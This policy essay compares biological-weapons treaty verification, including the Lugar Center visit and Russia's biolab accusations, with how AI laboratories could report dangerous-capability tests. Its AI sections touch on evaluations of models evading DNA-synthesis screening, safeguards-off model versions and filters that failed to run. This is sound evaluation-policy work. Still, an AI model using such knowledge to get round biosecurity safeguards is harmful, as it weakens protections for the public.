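Some parts of the forms are harder to fake than others. A government that lies about budgets, contractors, staff numbers or publications runs some risk of being caught, because these leave traces elsewhere, such as in company accounts, job advertisements and journals, while a statement of aims does not. Lists of laws and vaccine factories are easy to supply and usually true, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a secret programme exists. If submissions keep rising and the extra forms consist mostly of such lists, they will not add much confidence.

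A declaration can also be useful years later, because it puts a government's account in writing. The American embarrassment of 2001 gives honest governments a reason to make their declarations complete, even if hardly anyone reads them at the time. But the Soviet Union's false account stood until an insider came forward.

Visits seem to work best when the visitors can choose where to go, ask unexpected questions and include people who doubt the host. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat partly met the last two conditions. The 1992 agreement promised all three at non-military sites but failed at the military ones. Peer reviews have usually allowed questions, but the host has chosen the place and sceptics have often stayed away. No BWC arrangement has offered all three conditions at the sites that cause most concern.

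### Where reform stands in December 2026

In 2022 the members set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include confidence-building and verification. The group must adopt its report by consensus, in time for a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that creating the group had broken a 21-year deadlock.

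By the end of the group's August 2026 session, members had formally or informally agreed to 93.5% of the draft report, including the whole section on confidence-building measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last difficulty in that section was how to balance proposals for changing the forms against proposals for voluntary measures. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a compromise. A 2025 draft proposed training, support for governments that start with one form, a better website and a process for reviewing the forms. These measures would help, but they mostly concern how forms are produced, and the main weakness is that nobody checks the completed forms.

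Verification is further behind. The draft would create another working group to discuss it, and by August members had agreed on most of the subjects the group might cover, but the United States raised questions about references to legally binding measures. The United States has its own proposal for using AI in BWC verification, which officials presented in Geneva in December 2025 with many details undecided.

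Members had also not settled whether the new bodies should make every decision by consensus, a rule that would let one government block them as the Ad Hoc Group's work was blocked in 2001. Trade controls were another problem. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The agreed passages have no effect unless members accept the whole report.

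The politics are not encouraging. In recent sessions most of the objections have come from Iran and Russia, whose ministers promised closer cooperation on the treaty a week before the August meeting. The annual meeting in December 2025 closed on the first of its three days because members could not agree on rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025).

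The Working Group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. That week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus and warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026). Bencini had cautioned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even with an agreement, inspections would be a long way off. When delegates discussed a future BWC organisation in December 2025, some said it would take a decade or more to set up, even if negotiations began at once.

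## What happens when the accuser does not want to be reassured?

Since at least 2018, Russia has accused the United States of developing biological weapons in laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine. No credible public evidence supports the charge. Georgia let foreign experts into its laboratory, the Pentagon published fact sheets, and Russia got a treaty meeting and a Security Council vote. Russian officials were still repeating the accusation at the United Nations in October 2026, by then citing American intelligence slides. Openness did little to change Russia's position, but it also had other audiences.

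### What the United States paid for

The Soviet Union left collections of dangerous microbes in several of the countries that replaced it. The Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program helps those countries secure the collections and detect outbreaks. It has worked in Ukraine under an agreement signed in August 2005. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a Pentagon fact sheet from 11 March 2022, which put the spending at about $200 million and the number of laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites at 46. The Ukrainian government owns and operates all of these sites, according to another fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

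A suspicious reader could still find plenty to worry about. The US military funded the programme, and DTRA, which runs it, also ran Bacchus, the secret project to build an imitation anthrax factory. Some of the sites had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme. However, a programme to secure dangerous microbes has to work at the sites that hold them.

Both governments had disclosed a good deal before the 2022 war. Georgia listed its main laboratory in its annual BWC declarations, and the US State Department explained the Ukrainian programme publicly in April 2020. Russia complained that the United States did not report its own work at the Georgian laboratory, according to Caucasus Watch's *Russia expresses concerns over Lugar Center*. This was a fair point to raise, because the BWC forms are open to interpretation when a foreign army rents space in a civilian laboratory.

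### The visit to Tbilisi

The Georgian laboratory is the Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi. Georgia owns it, but the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a US military medical institute, is a tenant and had nine military staff there in 2018. That July, Georgia invited every BWC member to visit. Germany offered to pay for travel, and visitors only had to accept the safety rules.

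Nineteen experts and diplomats from 17 countries came on 14 and 15 November, with three observers. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) lists the countries, which included Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mali, Myanmar and Uganda as well as the United States, Britain and Germany. Neither Russia nor China came. In a statement that the United Nations circulated in 2022, Georgia said it had invited Russian experts and received a "strict refusal".

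Lentzos (2018), a researcher at King's College London who was one of the observers, describes the visit in *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia*. The visitors toured the laboratories, warehouses and roof, questioned staff, and saw documents they asked for, such as safety committee minutes. Four visitors with the right training spent three hours in the high-containment laboratory. The group also saw the American unit's laboratory and offices, where the research included the causes of fevers and stomach infections.

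The centre was using less high-containment space than its builders had planned, which from outside might look like hidden capacity for weapons work. Going inside let the visitors check. The hosts explained that some of the rooms had failed certification and that staff now used them for lower-risk work, such as testing blood samples. The visitors compared the floor areas with Georgia's declaration and found that they matched.

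The visit also had limits. Escorts went everywhere with the visitors, who could not bring cameras and took no samples. The visitors were careful to say that they had observed nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, because they could judge only what they saw. Lentzos recalls no real disagreement among them, but they spent nearly three hours on a short report because they knew how politicians would use it.

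Georgia also wanted to win over the public, which made it harder for officials to ask questions. The hosts opened the first briefing to the press, including at least one Russian television channel, and a deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". Many of the officials could not speak in front of cameras, so nobody asked anything when the hosts invited questions, and the useful questions came later in private.

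Russia dismissed the findings of the 2018 visit to Georgia's Lugar Center within a month. Agenda.ge's *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia* (2018) quotes its foreign ministry on a "superficial report" by "anonymous international experts". But by then the team leader, from Malaysia's defence ministry, had presented the findings at a public event in Geneva where the Russian delegation spoke. According to Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*, Russia later said a visit would make sense only if its experts could enter every laboratory, including those under American control, and see every document they requested. The 2018 visitors had already entered all the laboratories, although their hosts had reserved the right to withhold some material.

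If Russia doubted the method, it could have sent a microbiologist in 2018 and published a list of whatever the hosts refused to show.

### The treaty meeting and the Security Council vote

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that there was a biological weapons programme in the country and used the accusation to help justify the war. It called an emergency meeting of the Security Council that March (UN News, 2022). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the UN knew of no such programme. But the UN had no mandate or technical capacity to investigate, so her statement could not settle the matter.

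Russia then used both of the treaty's procedures for suspected violations. It first asked for consultations under Article V, and the members met in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia put its questions, and the United States and Ukraine described their joint work. The meeting made no finding either way. Its members decided by consensus, and they included Russia and both of the countries it accused. *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Caught Repeating Russian Propaganda*, an article on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, wrongly summarises the outcome as a finding of no evidence.

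In October 2022 Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate, so Russia and the United States would both have helped judge their own dispute. The Council voted on the proposal on 2 November.

| Vote | Council members |
|---|---|
| For | Russia, China |
| Against | United States, United Kingdom, France |
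| Abstained | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto.

### What the United States released in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, revived the accusation. Its outgoing head, Tulsi Gabbard, had spoken publicly about "U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine" in 2022, as a former congresswoman. ODNI's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), announced evidence that the government had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. It alleged that powerful people had covered this up and that some of the laboratories had done "dangerous Gain-of-Function research", experiments that give a microbe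 new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

The evidence itself, ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), consists of four slides:

- The first, with much of its text blacked out, contains an intelligence assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv. EurAsian Times' *Tulsi Gabbard blows lid off U.S. biolabs network* quotes its conclusion that the institute probably held some dangerous pathogens and "almost certainly remains vulnerable" to Russian information operations, seizure or damage.
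- The second has the title "Ukraine: Over 40 Labs Built and Supported". Its bullet points include "Storage of BW Pathogens from Soviet Era" (BW stands for biological weapons or warfare), training for Ukrainian scientists, and a list of diseases from anthrax to Ebola.
- The third gives the contractors, permits and costs for four laboratories, which cost between $1.7 million and $3.5 million each.
- The fourth is a diagram with the title "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry". A note adds that the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other highly infectious viruses.

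The text that ODNI left visible does not describe anyone developing a weapon or mention gain-of-function research. The figure of "over 40 labs" was not new, since the Pentagon had published a count of 46 four years earlier. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, pointed out that none of the slides came from a finished intelligence product. The activist Laura Loomer said that the diagram closely matched one on page 83 of Russia's 2022 submission to the Security Council. Russia had said that it captured the contractor's document behind that diagram during the invasion. If Loomer is right, Russian officials could now cite their own exhibit as a US government release.

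They cited the release repeatedly, according to Russian state media:

- On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called it further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC. RT's *МО России* (2026) adds that he promised to pursue the matter in international forums.
- On 4 September Alexei Shevtsov, a deputy secretary of Russia's own Security Council, said the Americans had finally found the courage to admit developing pathogens that act selectively, in the words quoted by RT's *Шевцов* (2026).
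- On 20 October the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN General Assembly committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed, or were still developing, components of biological weapons. In RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026), he says Gabbard's admission confirms that Russia's complaints were justified.
- The next day RIA Novosti reported his claim that the United States had directly labelled a laboratory in Odesa as a place of "bioweapons storage".

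The claims grew as officials repeated them. The selective pathogens in Shevtsov's claim do not appear in the slides' text, where the closest item is the note on virus genomes. Vorontsov's phrase resembles the bullet point about Soviet-era storage but omits the words "pathogens" and "from Soviet Era". The omission matters because a freezer of old Soviet anthrax samples that a health ministry keeps under guard is not a store of weapons.

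### Whose mind did openness change?

Openness made no visible difference to Russia's official position. Some Russian officials may sincerely believe the accusation, since the Soviet Union hid its own weapons programme inside a civilian organisation and they might expect others to do the same. But Ken Alibek, who helped run that programme, changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. A sincere sceptic has reason to visit, so Russia's refusal to do so in 2018 suggests that the accusation was useful to its government whether or not it was true. If so, no amount of access would have led Russia to withdraw it.

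The evidence on undecided states is more encouraging, though limited. Colombia, Iraq, Malaysia and Mali sent people to Tbilisi and then co-sponsored the report on the visit, so they were willing to support its findings in public. In the 2022 vote, all ten elected members of the Council abstained on Russia's proposal. The visit explains little of Russia's failure to win their support, because none of the ten had taken part and the disputed laboratories were now in Ukraine. The invasion probably influenced them more. Even Albania and Norway, both NATO members, abstained, so the abstentions are weak evidence of whether a government believed the charge.

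The 2026 release may make undecided states harder to persuade. DTRA's fact sheet denies that its programme sponsors any gain-of-function research, while ODNI's press release alleges such research at some US-funded laboratories. Both statements could be true, because they cover different sets of laboratories, some of which other bodies also fund. But a diplomat in Nairobi or Brasília would see two parts of the US government apparently contradicting each other.

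In the United States, disclosure did not prevent belief in a cover-up. *Russia's bioweapon conspiracy theory finds support in U.S* (Klepper and Fichera, 2022) described Americans taking up the Russian claim within weeks of the invasion, just as the Pentagon was publishing its figures. Four years later, ODNI told the public that officials had "knowingly withheld" the evidence, and Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* relayed ODNI's argument that the documents validated concerns once dismissed as misinformation. These reports do not measure how many people were persuaded, but they suggest that a fact sheet has little effect on people who never see it or who distrust its author. The State Department's 2020 explanation is no longer online, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*, so Americans who want to check the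 claim of a cover-up have one fewer official source.

### Does disclosure only feed propaganda?

A government or company in this position might conclude that it should publish less. The slides support that view. They list real laboratories, contractors and costs, and DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti-Ukraine media narratives* argues that the danger lay in arranging such details to imply something false. The Kyiv Independent reports that a Russian bot network put out at least six fake videos about the release in one day.

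Russia had made the same accusation for years without help from ODNI, and people who fake videos do not need genuine documents. Silence would mainly have hurt those trying to check the claims. Journalists could show that the Pentagon had already published the number of laboratories. Anyone who reads English can compare Vorontsov's words with the slide. Without a public record, an undecided government would have to choose between a Russian accusation and an American denial.

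The objection is stronger when it comes to wording. "Storage of BW Pathogens" was easy to misquote in a way that "security upgrades for old Soviet microbe collections" would not have been. Both describe the same facts, but only the second includes the protective purpose, which an opponent would have to cut deliberately.

AI laboratories already publish sentences that are easier to misuse than anything in the slides. A speaker at the UN could quote Anthropic's warning about how much Mythos 5 could help attackers without its safeguards, omit the reason for the warning, and present it as an admission. A company cannot prevent this, but it can state the purpose and limits of a test in the same sentence as the alarming result, and keep the original online at a permanent address, so that an official from an undecided country can find what was left out in a minute.

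A laboratory also has to prepare for its own government to misrepresent its tests. The most useful document Russia obtained in this dispute came from Washington, where a senior official was making a domestic argument about pandemic research and the previous administration. Officials could use an AI company's test results in a similar argument, and a rival would then quote the government's version, not the company's. Foreign experts who had already examined the tests could contradict that version without relying on the word of the company or its government.

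## What should laboratories publish about their tests, and what should they hold back?

Laboratories should publish why they ran their dangerous-capability tests, who paid for them, who received the results and what the laboratory did next. They should hold back exact questions, attack plans and any result that shows an attacker which step a model makes easier. Their current reports contain much more about scores and methods than about who funded the tests and who received the results. Scores and methods help readers judge whether a test was rigorous, but they don't show that it was defensive, because a careful weapons programme would also run rigorous tests.

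### What laboratories disclose now

The main public record is the system card, a report that a company publishes with each new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, includes the full scales that its experts used to rate attack scenarios. On the feasibility scale, 0 means fundamental errors across several steps and 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. The card also names outside organisations that helped to build the tests, including SecureBio and Deloitte. It links the results to Anthropic's decision to keep the wider restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5, even though it judged that the new model fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

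Outsiders can use this kind of detail to look for gaps. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that, as far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring. The system card also includes a dated list of changes made after the release.

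Meta's report on its Code World Model, from May 2026, sorts the biological and chemical tests by how sensitive they are:

- Public tests, which anyone can obtain, cover scientific literature, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences.
- Private dual-use tests cover skills that both ordinary researchers and attackers need. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of them.
- Private high-risk tests follow the steps of work on harmful agents, or on stand-ins chosen to resemble them. Meta built two of these itself.

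Meta names the tests in all three groups and keeps the questions in the last two private. This seems good, because readers learn that the most sensitive tests exist and roughly what they are for without seeing the questions.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to redact sensitive details from them, such as details about its training methods and the "organizations with whom we work". Withholding the names of these organisations is awkward, because a foreign government would particularly want to know them.

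### What the law requires

The law now requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

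EU rules require companies to tell regulators more than they tell the public. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses what the act calls systemic risk. They have to publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk.

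Anthropic says that both the Californian act and the EU code apply to it. Legislators designed these rules to protect the public, not to reassure foreign governments. Neither requires a company to publish who ordered a test or which governments received the unpublished results.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to reporting such tests. Its authors consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. It has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, and it mainly concerns question sets and automated tasks. Uplift trials need further information that the first version does not cover.

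| Group | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability tested and the kind of attacker it concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. If people graded the answers: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model did: which model, how it worked and whether anyone compared its marks with other graders' |
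| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on and how hard testers tried to get round them; the prompts, tools and further training they used |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the same test: who they were, how they scored, and their time, tools and incentives. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison |
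| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it, and whether testers registered this beforehand; a forecast for the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller version. A report meets the minimum for the sample-question criterion by printing one question and answer, with any dangerous parts blacked out. For full credit, it must also state whether the question is typical of the test. Graders give one point if a report satisfies a criterion, half a point if it partly satisfies it, and nothing otherwise.

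Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. A test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet 23, and a multiple-choice exam with a human baseline has to meet 20. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a test only if the report fully satisfies every criterion. Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's uplift study, say in their summary of STREAM that no model report had done so.

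The criteria on interpretation are probably the hardest for companies, because companies have to reveal their judgement as well as their data. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a laboratory tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would only mean that more tests were needed. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 is less helpful, as Mowshowitz complained. It reports that no plan from one exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but a reader cannot tell how close that is to the threshold.

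STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the report clearly described the test's faults.

### When a result helps an attacker

Even without instructions, a test report can create an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. In Amazon's study, for example, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift for radiological attacks but not for the other three types, so an attacker who reads it learns where the model was most useful. The hazard is limited because the researchers tested a pre-release version and Amazon used the findings to plan safeguards, but other companies' models may have similar strengths.

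A model's weaknesses can be sensitive too. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5.1 made some errors of scale and guessed some of its figures, and an attacker could use that finding to decide what to double-check. Publishing it in general terms seems reasonable, because anyone who used the model for long would probably discover it, but listing the exact steps where the errors occurred does not. Publicity can also draw attention to a weapon, as the al-Qaeda message that Leitenberg quotes suggests.

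Many of the details that reviewers need would also help attackers. A score for each step would help reviewers judge whether a model removes a real obstacle or only answers exam questions well, but it would help an attacker judge the same thing.

### Four ways to report more safely

Companies can publish an average instead of a score for each step. Suppose an older model scores 40% on each of eight steps, and a new one scores 95% on one step and 40% on the rest. The average rises only from 40% to about 47%, which hides the dangerous step from attackers but also hides a large jump in ability from everyone else. A company that publishes only averages should state whether any single step changed sharply, and give the details to someone outside the company who can assess them.

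A laboratory could put sensitive details in a sealed annex that only chosen readers see. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the company leaves the sensitive information out of the public report, shows it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report using material withheld from the public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. The review was about AI research, but the method would also suit biology.

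A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later that it has not altered a secret document. The company combines the document with a long random number, runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, and changing a single comma would produce a different string. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a short document, such as a list of pass marks, and checking the guess against the string. If an inspector later asks for the document, the company hands over the file and the random number, and the inspector repeats the calculation to check that the strings match.

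A laboratory could use a cryptographic commitment to fix its pass marks before a test without revealing them. The commitment would prove that a document existed and has not changed, but not that the document is true or that it is the only one. A dishonest laboratory could commit to two different pass marks and later reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, laboratories should publish a numbered list of tests with exactly one commitment for each.

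Some information also becomes safer to publish with time. A company can describe a trick for getting past its filters once it has blocked the trick, but a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. Models change quickly, so a delayed report may be out of date when it appears. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A company that delays part of a report should give a release date for that part, because otherwise readers cannot tell a delay from a refusal to publish.

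### Rigorous does not mean defensive

A weapons programme measuring how much a model could help would need a clear picture of the attacker, skilled graders, a fair comparison group and strong elicitation. In principle, its report could meet all of STREAM's criteria. One test in Anthropic's card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks at DNA synthesis companies. A better description of the scoring would make the result more reliable, but a foreign analyst could not learn from it why the testers wanted the result.

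To judge the purpose, an outsider needs other information:

- **The decision the test was for.** A laboratory that wrote down beforehand which safeguards depended on the result has better evidence than one that explains its reasons afterwards.
- **Who ordered the test and who paid.** A company testing its own product has an obvious peaceful motive. A test for an intelligence agency might also be defensive, but it needs more explanation.
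- **Who received the results, including the unpublished parts.** For models above its higher threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers, who could then plan detection and response. That is sensible, but a rival would want to know which policymakers.
- **The safeguard decision that followed.** Because of its concerns about dual-use abilities, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which presumably cost it customers. Yet a state that wanted a capability for itself would also keep it from the public. The decision is better evidence if it restricts the company's own staff and government customers too.
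- **What the laboratory destroyed and what it kept.** Someone planning to use attack plans or a safeguards-off model would have more reason to keep them.

STREAM covers the safeguard decision, and its criteria on threat relevance partly cover a test's purpose. None of its criteria call for a laboratory to report who paid for a test, everyone who received the results, or what the laboratory destroyed.

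Most of this missing information would not help an attacker much. Someone planning to spread a disease gains nothing from knowing that a government institute paid for a virology exam. Companies may have commercial, legal or political reasons to keep such facts private, but they can't usually cite information hazards as the reason. But evidence of rigour, such as questions, prompts and scores for each step, is often dangerous to publish.

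Evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States are already working on a common reporting format. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes their meetings, which NTI organises with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. The planned template has fields for the objective of a test, the system and procedure, the results, their limits and the decision they are meant to inform. Participants may discuss only information already public, and they may not share exact prompts, ways round safeguards or biological protocols. The planned fields do not include funding or recipients. The group would be a good place to propose adding them, since its Chinese members could explain which entries their government would find informative.

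### A one-page declaration

A laboratory could give this information in a yearly declaration modelled on the form that members of the Biological Weapons Convention use to report their biodefence programmes. The example below uses an invented company, Larkfield AI, and invented figures. Anyone can read the public entries. Restricted entries go to the national AI institute and to outside reviewers the company has agreed to in advance. Withheld material stays with its owner, but the company declares that it exists.

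| Line | Entry for the year | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | To choose safeguards for two models before release | Public | Reveals no method |
| 2. Who ordered the tests | Larkfield's safety team, 19; the national AI institute, 2 | Public | Shows whose questions the tests answered |
| 3. Who paid | Larkfield, $13 million; the institute, $1 million; military and intelligence bodies, nothing | Public | Readers can compare it with accounts and contracts |
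| 4. Who did the work | 41 staff and three named contractors, with each contractor's share of the money | Public, except staff names (restricted) | Thieves or foreign agents could target individuals |
| 5. Types of test | 14 question sets, four agent tasks, two expert exercises, one laboratory trial | Public | Shows the size of the programme |
| 6. Overall scores | Averages and margins of error for 20 tests | Public | Of little use to an attacker |
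| 7. Scores for each step | In an annex | Restricted | Would show which steps the model makes easier |
| 8. Safeguards-off models | Two versions, used by 17 people | Numbers public; storage restricted | Storage details would help a thief |
| 9. Biological and chemical material | Harmless bacteria only | Public | Bears directly on the weapons treaties |
| 10. Who received unpublished results | The national institute and one allied institute | Public | Shows who could use the findings |
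| 11. Decisions | Delayed one release by three weeks; widened the biology filter | Public | Links the tests to protection |
| 12. Destroyed or kept | Deleted one safeguards-off version and 60 attack plans; kept one version and 12 plans | Numbers public; deletion records restricted | The records describe internal security |
| 13. Questions, prompts and attack plans | A hash of each file | Hashes public; files withheld | The files could help an attacker or spoil future tests |
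| 14. Omissions | One chemistry test for the institute, with classified results | Existence public; contents withheld | A later leak would not reveal an unknown test |

A rival will care most about the lines on who ordered the tests, who paid for them and who received the results. Line 3 requires Larkfield to answer explicitly about military and intelligence money, whereas the early treaty forms let the Soviet Union mislead by omission. A company that had taken secret money would have to lie or leave the entry blank.

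A blank entry might be innocent, because the law can forbid a company to reveal classified contracts. In that case, Larkfield should mark the entry as withheld and give the legal reason. This would make readers more suspicious, so the home government might dislike the question. But a false denial would do far more damage if it were discovered.

Line 14 will probably attract the most attention. Larkfield cannot show that the classified test was defensive, and a hostile government could quote the entry as an admission. Larkfield should still include the line, because leaving it out would look better only until someone discovered the test. If the institute allows it, the entry should state the test's protective purpose.

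### Are declarations cheap talk?

A dishonest laboratory could write a reassuring entry on the form's line about purpose but, as with the treaty forms, entries about money and contractors are harder to fake. To hide a military contract, a company would need its accountants, its contractors and the customer to keep quiet. California also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for such companies, but a court case could expose documents they would rather keep private.

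Declarations also make the later discovery of a hidden project stronger evidence that a programme is offensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented programmes, one with a hidden project had a 53% chance of being offensive. Suppose a yearly form led honest laboratories to declare nearly everything, so that only 1% of the 900 defensive programmes still had a hidden project, instead of 5%. Investigators would then find nine of these and the same 50 offensive ones, and the chance would rise to 85%. Honest laboratories would benefit because fewer of them would have a hidden project to be discovered. The effect depends on someone looking for undeclared projects, and on a form specific enough that omitting one is clearly a breach.

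Companies sometimes disclose facts that hurt them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the biological-weapons filters it introduced in May 2025 did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Most press coverage led with other findings, so if Anthropic had left this one out, the omission might have gone unnoticed. The admission makes the rest of the report somewhat more believable, but it is little evidence of who paid for the tests, because a company hiding a weapons contract could also admit to an unrelated mistake.

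## Who should be allowed to check, and what could they see?

A laboratory's declaration about its tests is more believable if outsiders can check it. So far, the outsiders with the best access are mostly American or from allied countries, and rival governments have little reason to trust them. Anthropic lets outside evaluators work in its offices almost as employees, and the US and British governments test models before release. There is no public record of an international body or a rival government inspecting an AI company's dangerous-capability tests.

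The most promising option is probably a small team from several countries, working under rules like those for chemical weapons inspectors. Those inspectors have to find out whether a site makes weapons, but without learning its owner's secrets.

### Seven possible checkers

The table starts with the checkers that a sceptical official abroad would probably trust least.

| Who checks | Reason to believe them | Reason for a rival to doubt them |
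|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own staff | They can see everything | Their employer decides what to publish |
| Paid contractors | They have a reputation to protect | The laboratory chooses and pays them |
| Independent evaluators | They can publish criticism | The laboratory can end their access |
| The home government's institute | It can consult weapons specialists | Its government may want the capability |
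| Allied institutes | They answer to a different government | Allies share intelligence |
| An international body | Its staff come from many countries | None yet exists for AI |
| The rival's own experts | The rival chose them | Other countries may not believe their findings |

The home government's institute is the hardest checker to rank by trustworthiness. An official in Brazil might trust it more than a small non-profit organisation because it has more expertise and can keep secrets, while an official in Beijing might trust it less because they suspect the lab is developing the capability for the US government.

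### What company staff and contractors can confirm

Company staff write the system cards and risk reports that make up most of the public record. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Contractors have helped write and run many of the tests. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and their safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. With so much money at stake, Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is checking.

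SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, is closer to the subject of weapons. It helped to build some of Anthropic's biology tests, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators. It also gives technical advice to the working group of Chinese and Western evaluators organised by NTI and Concordia AI. It could therefore explain the tests to Chinese specialists better than most organisations, but as an inspector it would partly be checking its own work. The working group cannot do the checking itself because its rules exclude audits and certification.

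### How much has METR seen?

METR has had the best-documented access of any independent evaluator. It mostly studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, not whether the systems could help make weapons, but the terms it has agreed with companies would matter for either.

METR's access has varied a great deal. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 difficult software tasks through an ordinary remote connection and received a little extra information. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

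In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The companies could not veto the public report, as some had been able to do with earlier evaluations.
- They could remove confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it considered the removals highly relevant to its conclusions.
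- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its information.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its conclusions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A check on weapons work would be seriously flawed if it let laboratories withdraw in secret, because the laboratory with the most to hide could leave before anyone outside knew it had taken part.

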